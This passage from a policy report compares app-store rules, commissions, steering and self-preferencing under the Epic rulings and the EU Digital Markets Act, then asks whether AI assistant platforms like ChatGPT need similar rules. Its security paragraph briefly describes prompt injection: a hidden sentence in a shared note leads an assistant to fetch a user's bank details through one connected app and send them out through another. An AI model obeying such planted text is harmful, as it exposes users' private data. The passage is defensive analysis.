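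Google lost its case against Epic before a jury in 2023. Judge James Donato's injunction of October 2024 required Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play in the United States. Google and Epic later proposed a milder settlement but withdrew it in July 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, quotes an analysis filed in court by the economist Nancy Rose, who thought the settlement was unlikely to help rival stores catch up in time. The injunction runs for three years, and Donato wants monthly reports on it.

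In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms designated by the European Commission. The Commission fined Apple €500 million over steering in April 2025. In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status for the iPhone's operating system and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026), and in August it announced new terms for Europe. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €430 million for its steering rules on Google Play and €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

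### Commissions on a $10 sale

The figures below are for a $10 digital purchase and ignore tax. A platform that handles the payment covers the card costs out of its commission. A developer that takes the payment itself also pays a payment company, here 59 cents (2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate). The European rates come from Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*, and most of the American ones from Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Google's rates come from an Apple court filing reported by the news site 9to5Mac.

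| Where the customer pays | Standard commission | Developer keeps | Reduced commission | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, US: inside the app | 30% | $7.00 | 15% | $8.50 |
| Apple, US: website link, January 2024 to April 2025 | 27% | $6.71 | 12% | $8.21 |
| Apple, US: website link, now | 0% | $9.41 | 0% | $9.41 |
| Apple, US: website link, as Apple proposes | 15% | $7.91 | 5% | $8.91 |
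| Google Play: website link | 20% | $7.41 | 15% | $7.91 |
| Apple, EU: inside the app, through Apple | 26% | $7.40 | 15% | $8.50 |
| Apple, EU: inside the app, through another payment company | 20% | $7.41 | 10% | $8.41 |
| Apple, EU: website link | 15% | $7.91 | 10% | $8.41 |
| Apple, EU: app from outside the App Store | 5% | $8.91 | 5% | $8.91 |
| Alexa skill, on Amazon's 2022 terms | 30% | $7.00 | 20% | $8.00 |
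| ChatGPT app: physical goods on the seller's website | 0% | $9.41 | 0% | $9.41 |

Small developers usually get the reduced rate, as do some of the platforms' partners. Commissions on subscriptions are often lower too. For example, Google charges 10% on subscriptions sold through links, and Apple has proposed 10% for renewals in the United States.

Apple deliberately set its 2024 link terms so that a standard developer was 29 cents worse off selling through a link than through Apple. It had taken 3 percentage points off its usual commission for the cost of payments, and it believed this was too little for many developers to adopt links. It had considered either charging no commission and restricting the links, or charging 27% and lifting most of the restrictions. It ultimately combined the 27% commission with the restrictions from the first plan.

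Apple's new European terms are less generous for small purchases than they look. A standard developer who switches to another payment company keeps one cent more on a $10 sale, while a small developer keeps nine cents less. Because the card-processing fee includes a fixed 30 cents per sale, a small developer comes out ahead only on sales above about $14.

Developers also lose some customers when they send them to a website to pay. Under today's American terms, a standard developer could lose a quarter of its buyers at the link and still earn more than through Apple. Under Apple's proposal, it could lose only about 11% and still come out ahead, and a small developer under 5%. The savings also depend on the size of the sale and the cost of running a checkout, according to eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases*. Apple told the court that developers accounting for "the lion's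 share of App Store revenue" could link out profitably, according to MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026). That could be true of large developers with loyal customers even if many small ones gain little.

The judge must apply a cost-based test. The Ninth Circuit said Apple may charge for what is "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links, plus some payment for the technology that the links directly use. Apple may not charge for security and privacy features. Epic says Apple's proposal is "far outside of the bounds" of that guidance, according to 9to5Mac. The European Commission uses a different standard. It accepts that Google may charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but found that Google charged too much and for too long.

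OpenAI has no general commission, so developers of ChatGPT apps don't yet have this problem. Alexa developers do, and so do those who run assistants on WhatsApp in Brazil. If OpenAI introduced a commission, a cost test would probably let it charge more than Apple on a small sale, since it pays for the computing behind every conversation. But a chat that ends in a $500 sale may take no more computing than one that ends in a $10 sale, so a percentage commission would be hard to justify by cost.

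### Steering

Apple's 2024 rules allowed links to external websites but made them nearly useless. A developer could show one link, on one page, in one of five approved wordings. The link could have no visible button shape around it and could not log the customer in on arrival. Apple then showed a full warning that the customer was leaving for an external website. Apple had studied how many customers each obstacle would drive away and calculated that, beyond a certain level of losses, developers would do better to stay with its own payment system. When the court first examined the plan in May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to use it.

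The Ninth Circuit upheld almost all of the judge's objections, but it let Apple stop developers from making their own links larger or more prominent than Apple's payment option, provided Apple allows those links equal treatment. American developers can now link to their own web stores without special permission, as long as they also offer Apple's payment system for the same digital items.

European developers have gained less freedom. They may now offer other payment systems alongside Apple's and set different prices for each. But Apple's option must be at least as prominent as any other, and the App Store page may not mention the alternatives. A developer must keep its choice of payment options for 12 months and report every outside transaction to Apple monthly, and Apple can audit the records. Apple charges commission on sales made within seven days after a customer taps a link out of the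 app. Although the EU has the stricter law, a developer whose European customers pay on its website currently owes Apple up to 15%, while it owes no commission on the same sale in the United States.

Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how each change Apple made for the EU came with new terms that helped it keep its position. Steering rules are therefore weak without some control over fees and design, because a store owner that can no longer restrict steering can use fees and design instead.

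OpenAI's steering rules are stricter than Apple's current U.S. rules. Acme Notes could put a button in its iPhone app that says "Subscribe for $8 on our website", but not in ChatGPT. Apple's ban on such buttons sent customers into Apple's payment system and earned it a commission. OpenAI has no such system for subscriptions, so its ban stops the sale altogether, and Acme loses income that OpenAI does not collect.

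### App review

No court or regulator has taken away Apple's right to review apps. In the Epic case, the courts accepted security as a legitimate reason for the App Store's closed design. Even in the EU, where developers can distribute apps outside the store, Apple checks each app through notarization, which Apple (2026) describes as a baseline review for basic functionality and protection from serious threats. In the United States, Google can require the rival stores it carries to block malware and respect intellectual property.

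Courts have been more skeptical of security justifications that a platform owner applies selectively. Apple said that links that log customers in automatically could leak private information, but it allowed such links for other purposes. It also showed no warning when an app sent customers elsewhere to pay for physical goods. The trial judge concluded that privacy and security were a pretext for the link restrictions, and the Ninth Circuit found no clear error.

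OpenAI's daily scans of apps' servers would probably pass this test, since they apply to every developer and address a real danger. Its ban on digital sales is harder to explain by payment fraud, because sellers of physical goods such as lamps may take card payments on their own websites from customers who find them in ChatGPT. Subscriptions bring other problems, such as customers being unable to cancel, but OpenAI could write rules about those.

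ChatGPT developers complained in 2026 about slow and mistaken rejections in app review, much as phone developers have for years, and the Epic rulings did little to help. Assistant owners could borrow an idea from notarization by checking security for every app that wants to connect and deciding separately which ones to list or recommend. OpenAI currently combines the two, because its guidelines also expect apps to do things that ChatGPT cannot do by itself.

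### Self-preferencing

The clearest findings on self-preferencing concern Google's search engine and Android. The Commission found that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions and richer visuals than similar services from other companies. Google has begun testing changes and has proposed ways to apply the same principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written search answers. The Commission's decision is one of the few official decisions on self-preferencing that already affect AI products.

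On July 2, 2026, the EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal in an older case about Android. The Commission had decided in 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position, partly through agreements to pre-install its apps on phones (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *the Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*). After that decision, Google offered phone makers separate licences and showed new Android users a choice of search engines, but it still handles the great majority of searches in Europe. The decision took eight years to become final, and by then AI assistants were competing with search engines to answer the same questions.

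Assistant platforms have the same conflict of interest. Examples include Alexa with Audible and ChatGPT with OpenAI's own documents, though neither has led to a finding against the company. In the search case, investigators could see from results pages whose service came first. Nobody outside OpenAI can check ChatGPT this way, because the service it chooses may depend on the wording of the request, the user's history and connected apps, and the model in use that week.

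### Other ways to install an app

Donato's injunction goes furthest here. Since July 22, 2026, Google has had to carry rival app stores inside its American store. Those stores can also list every Google Play app whose developer has not opted out, as Siddiqui (2026) explains in *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*. A new store can therefore offer apps without first persuading thousands of developers to join. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, expected the big developers to opt out, except perhaps game makers.

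Google then made rival app stores awkward to reach. In August, Judge Donato found "anti-competitive friction" in the process, according to Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction': Google Must Fix App Store Search*. He gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*. As with Apple's treatment of links, a judge had to rule again on the details after the platform had formally complied.

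Apple still lets Americans install iPhone apps only through the App Store, but Europeans can use other stores or, for some apps, a developer's website. Under earlier European terms, a developer that chose this route paid €0.50 for each first yearly installation above a million. A free app with three million such installations owed €1 million a year even if it earned nothing. From October 2026 Apple charges 5% of digital sales instead, so an app with no digital sales owes nothing. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, told reporters that removing the installation fee could make competition fairer between developers with different business models.

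The nearest equivalent on assistants to installing a phone app from outside the official store is connecting an app by its address. Claude lets users paste in the address of an MCP server that is not in its directory, and ChatGPT has a developer mode that does the same. This helps programmers and companies, but most people will not search for a server address, and the assistant's owner can add warnings or remove the option. No company runs a rival app store inside ChatGPT. Requiring one might achieve little, because ChatGPT would still choose the app when users asked it for help, unless the rival store had some influence over that choice.

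### Where the comparison breaks down

Several assistants compete for the same users, and opening another assistant is much easier than buying another phone. This should restrain OpenAI more than competition from Android restrained Apple, if people are willing to switch assistants for a single task.

An assistant app also runs on its developer's own servers. After Apple removed Fortnite in August 2020, the game did not return to the US App Store until May 2025, and people who already had it stopped getting updates. If OpenAI removed a note-taking app from ChatGPT, subscribers could still open their notes on the developer's website.

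Phone users could always visit a developer's website instead of using its app. Apple's rules mattered because they kept developers from telling users that the website was cheaper. Websites can replace assistant apps more easily than they can replace phone games, because most assistant apps only connect to a service that works fully in a browser, while a phone game needs to run on the phone.

ChatGPT apps began without a commission. Apple was defending established income in court, so it had a strong reason to make each concession as narrow as possible. OpenAI has no such income to protect yet, so agreeing to fair terms now would cost it less. But a court also has no commission to find excessive, and OpenAI may not have written its harshest terms yet.

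Other differences give assistants more control than phones have. An assistant may choose an app afresh for every request, so a developer can lose an existing customer's next sale without the customer noticing. A phone store influences the first download, but after that the customer can open the app directly from its icon.

The remedies for phones also depend on things a judge can see, such as the size of two buttons or the number of taps needed to install a store. If ChatGPT answers a request with its own document tool and never mentions Acme, there are no buttons to compare. An order for equal treatment would have to rely on probabilities, such as how often the model picks each suitable app across thousands of similar requests, and OpenAI would have to keep and share the records.

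Memory and permissions also make it harder for users to switch assistants. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude can ask ChatGPT for a list of what it remembers and paste it into Claude, but connected apps and permissions do not transfer. This weakens the argument from competition, because installing a second assistant is easy but making it as useful as the first takes much more work.

Past disputes also favour developers in that companies that invite them to build on a platform seem to take on more legal risk than companies that never do. Apple designed a closed store and mostly won in the United States, while Google promoted Android as open and lost because it discouraged rivals. The Commission's order on WhatsApp similarly depends on Meta having opened its interface to other companies and later shut them out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have all invited outside developers, but a court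 would still have to find that the company being sued had enough market power.

### Assistants inside phone platforms

The owners of assistant platforms are themselves developers in Apple's and Google's stores, so store terms also affect the developers who build on those platforms. For example, in November 2025 Apple announced the Mini Apps Partner Program for apps that host small programs made by other developers with web technology. A host that meets Apple's conditions pays a 15% commission instead of 30% on qualifying digital purchases. ChatGPT is a plausible host if it starts selling digital goods, because Apple's review guidelines group chatbots and plug-ins with mini apps, and the panels that ChatGPT apps display use web technology.

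If Acme could sell a $10 plan inside ChatGPT's iPhone app and OpenAI took a 10% commission, Acme would keep $7.50 at Apple's 15% rate and $6 at Apple's standard 30% rate. Apple now charges nothing on links to outside websites in the United States, so if OpenAI let Acme link to its own site, Acme would keep $8.41 after card costs and OpenAI's commission. Apple's August proposal would charge members of the mini-app program 10% on links, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026), and would cut Acme's share to $7.41.

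When two platforms each charge a fee on the same sale, their combined fee tends to be higher than a single owner of both would charge, because neither accounts for the sales the other loses because of its fee. This may help explain why OpenAI limits apps to selling physical goods, on which Apple charges no commission. OpenAI has not given this reason, and it has others, such as not having a billing system for developers.

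In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into Siri gave OpenAI users and requests that other assistants could not get, and that Apple favoured ChatGPT over xAI's Grok in the App Store and delayed updates to Grok. Apple said its store was fair and free of bias. That autumn the judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the alleged conduct could be illegal if it took place.

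The Chinese assistant DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, when Apple's agreement with OpenAI was already in force. This weakens the claim about rankings, because it shows that Apple had not closed the chart to rivals. The claim about Siri is stronger, because a feature built into the phone reaches people who never visit the app store. A win for xAI would mainly help large companies that already have their own assistant, and small developers would gain little unless it also opened Siri to them.

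European regulators have gone further in opening phones to rival assistants. Google's Gemini has full access to Android, while other assistants have only limited access to important functions. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) describes measures that require Google to let users wake another assistant by voice, as they do with "Hey Google". These assistants will also be able to act inside other apps, for example to order a taxi, suggest replies in a chat, or answer questions about a place the user recently visited. The Commission issued the measures on July 16, 2026, and they should reach users from July 2027. From January 2027 Google must also share anonymised search data with eligible rivals, including chatbots that can search.

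Acme would benefit indirectly if the measures kept several strong assistants in the market. But the measures open Android to other assistants without opening those assistants to outside apps. OpenAI could use the measures to reach Android users on better terms and still decide alone whether ChatGPT ever suggests Acme Notes. A taxi company might even be worse off, because a rider who orders through an assistant no longer sees the company's own offers.

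*AI is killing the app economy and building its successor* (Olson, 2026) reports that only eight of the 195 startups (about 4%) in the latest spring class of Y Combinator, a startup program, had a phone app as their main product, compared with about 15% in 2013. Many developers now build tools for Claude or ChatGPT. Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, is more cautious. He kept Airbnb out of ChatGPT when OpenAI first opened it to apps, and now thinks Apple, Google "or somebody" must build a new kind of operating system for agents, according to *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* (Parekh, 2026). Airbnb can wait because it handles more than $100 billion a year on its own service.

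### Whether to regulate assistants early

The best argument for acting early is how long the phone cases took. American iPhone developers won the right to link to their own websites in 2021 but had no links worth using until May 2025. The Ninth Circuit thought it impossible to count the developers who would have used links sooner, so nobody could compensate them. A small assistant company that loses its customers for four years will go out of business before a ruling can help it. Teresa Ribera made a similar argument about WhatsApp, where the European Commission acted before the market for assistants had settled.

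Consumer groups also want firm enforcement. BEUC's *European Commission is right to prevent Google's anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026) supports the Google decisions and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to selling subscriptions outside Google Play. Rules for AI assistants would be easier to follow now than after a company had come to depend on commission revenue.

One argument against applying similar rules to AI assistants is that little is known about which rules will matter. OpenAI has replaced its format for outside apps twice since 2023, and a detailed rule about its first plugins would have been out of date within a year. Most complaints about phone app stores concerned commissions, which ChatGPT does not charge. Regulation can also deprive consumers of features. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) is subtitled "Fines, delayed features and unclear benefits", and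 Apple has held some iPhone features back from Europe, blaming the law. Whether the law or Apple is more responsible for those delays is disputed, but users go without the features in either case.

Platform owners argue that control funds investment and protects users. Someone has to pay for the models, the app checks and the service for free users, who make the audience worth having. A limit on what OpenAI could charge developers might lead it to charge subscribers more or give away less. Anderson and Bedre Defolie's economic model supports this concern, with a capped commission attracting more apps but fewer consumers. The Ninth Circuit partly accepted the argument about investment when it allowed Apple some payment for its technology.

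Security is a stronger argument for letting owners restrict assistant apps than it was for letting them restrict phone payments. When an assistant reads text from an app, it may mistake part of the text for instructions. A hidden sentence in a shared note could make the assistant look up the user's bank details through one connected app and send them out through another. Phone systems keep apps largely separate, while an assistant is useful because it combines them. An owner that had to admit every app would need strong controls on what the apps could do together. Google similarly argues that both developers and users rely on its store's security, according to Android Authority (2026). The Apple case supports accepting a security rule that applies equally to the owner's own products and being suspicious of one that does not.

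The case for early rules depends largely on whether people would change assistants to keep an app. If they would, OpenAI has to treat popular developers fairly or lose users, and early rules would add cost for little gain. Otherwise, waiting will leave developers with the same choice phone developers had, between poor terms and years in court. Until somebody measures this, requiring owners to give notice, explain removals and record how the assistant chooses apps seems safer than limiting prices. These requirements would cost an honest owner little and would give a later court the evidence that took years to extract in the phone cases. However, they would not stop an owner from favouring its own products in the meantime.

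The EU could apply some rules without a new law, because the Digital Markets Act already covers virtual assistants. A service normally qualifies if its owner is large enough and, for three years, the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. ChatGPT easily has enough monthly users, but its directory had only 888 apps in May 2026, so it might not have enough business users unless the Commission also counted the makers of custom GPTs.

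The Commission can also designate a company that it expects to become entrenched soon, and apply only part of the law to it. The available rules cover steering, data portability and developers' freedom to charge different prices elsewhere, but not the owner favouring its own products in rankings. Acme Notes could therefore get a link to its checkout, but no protection if ChatGPT kept choosing OpenAI's documents.
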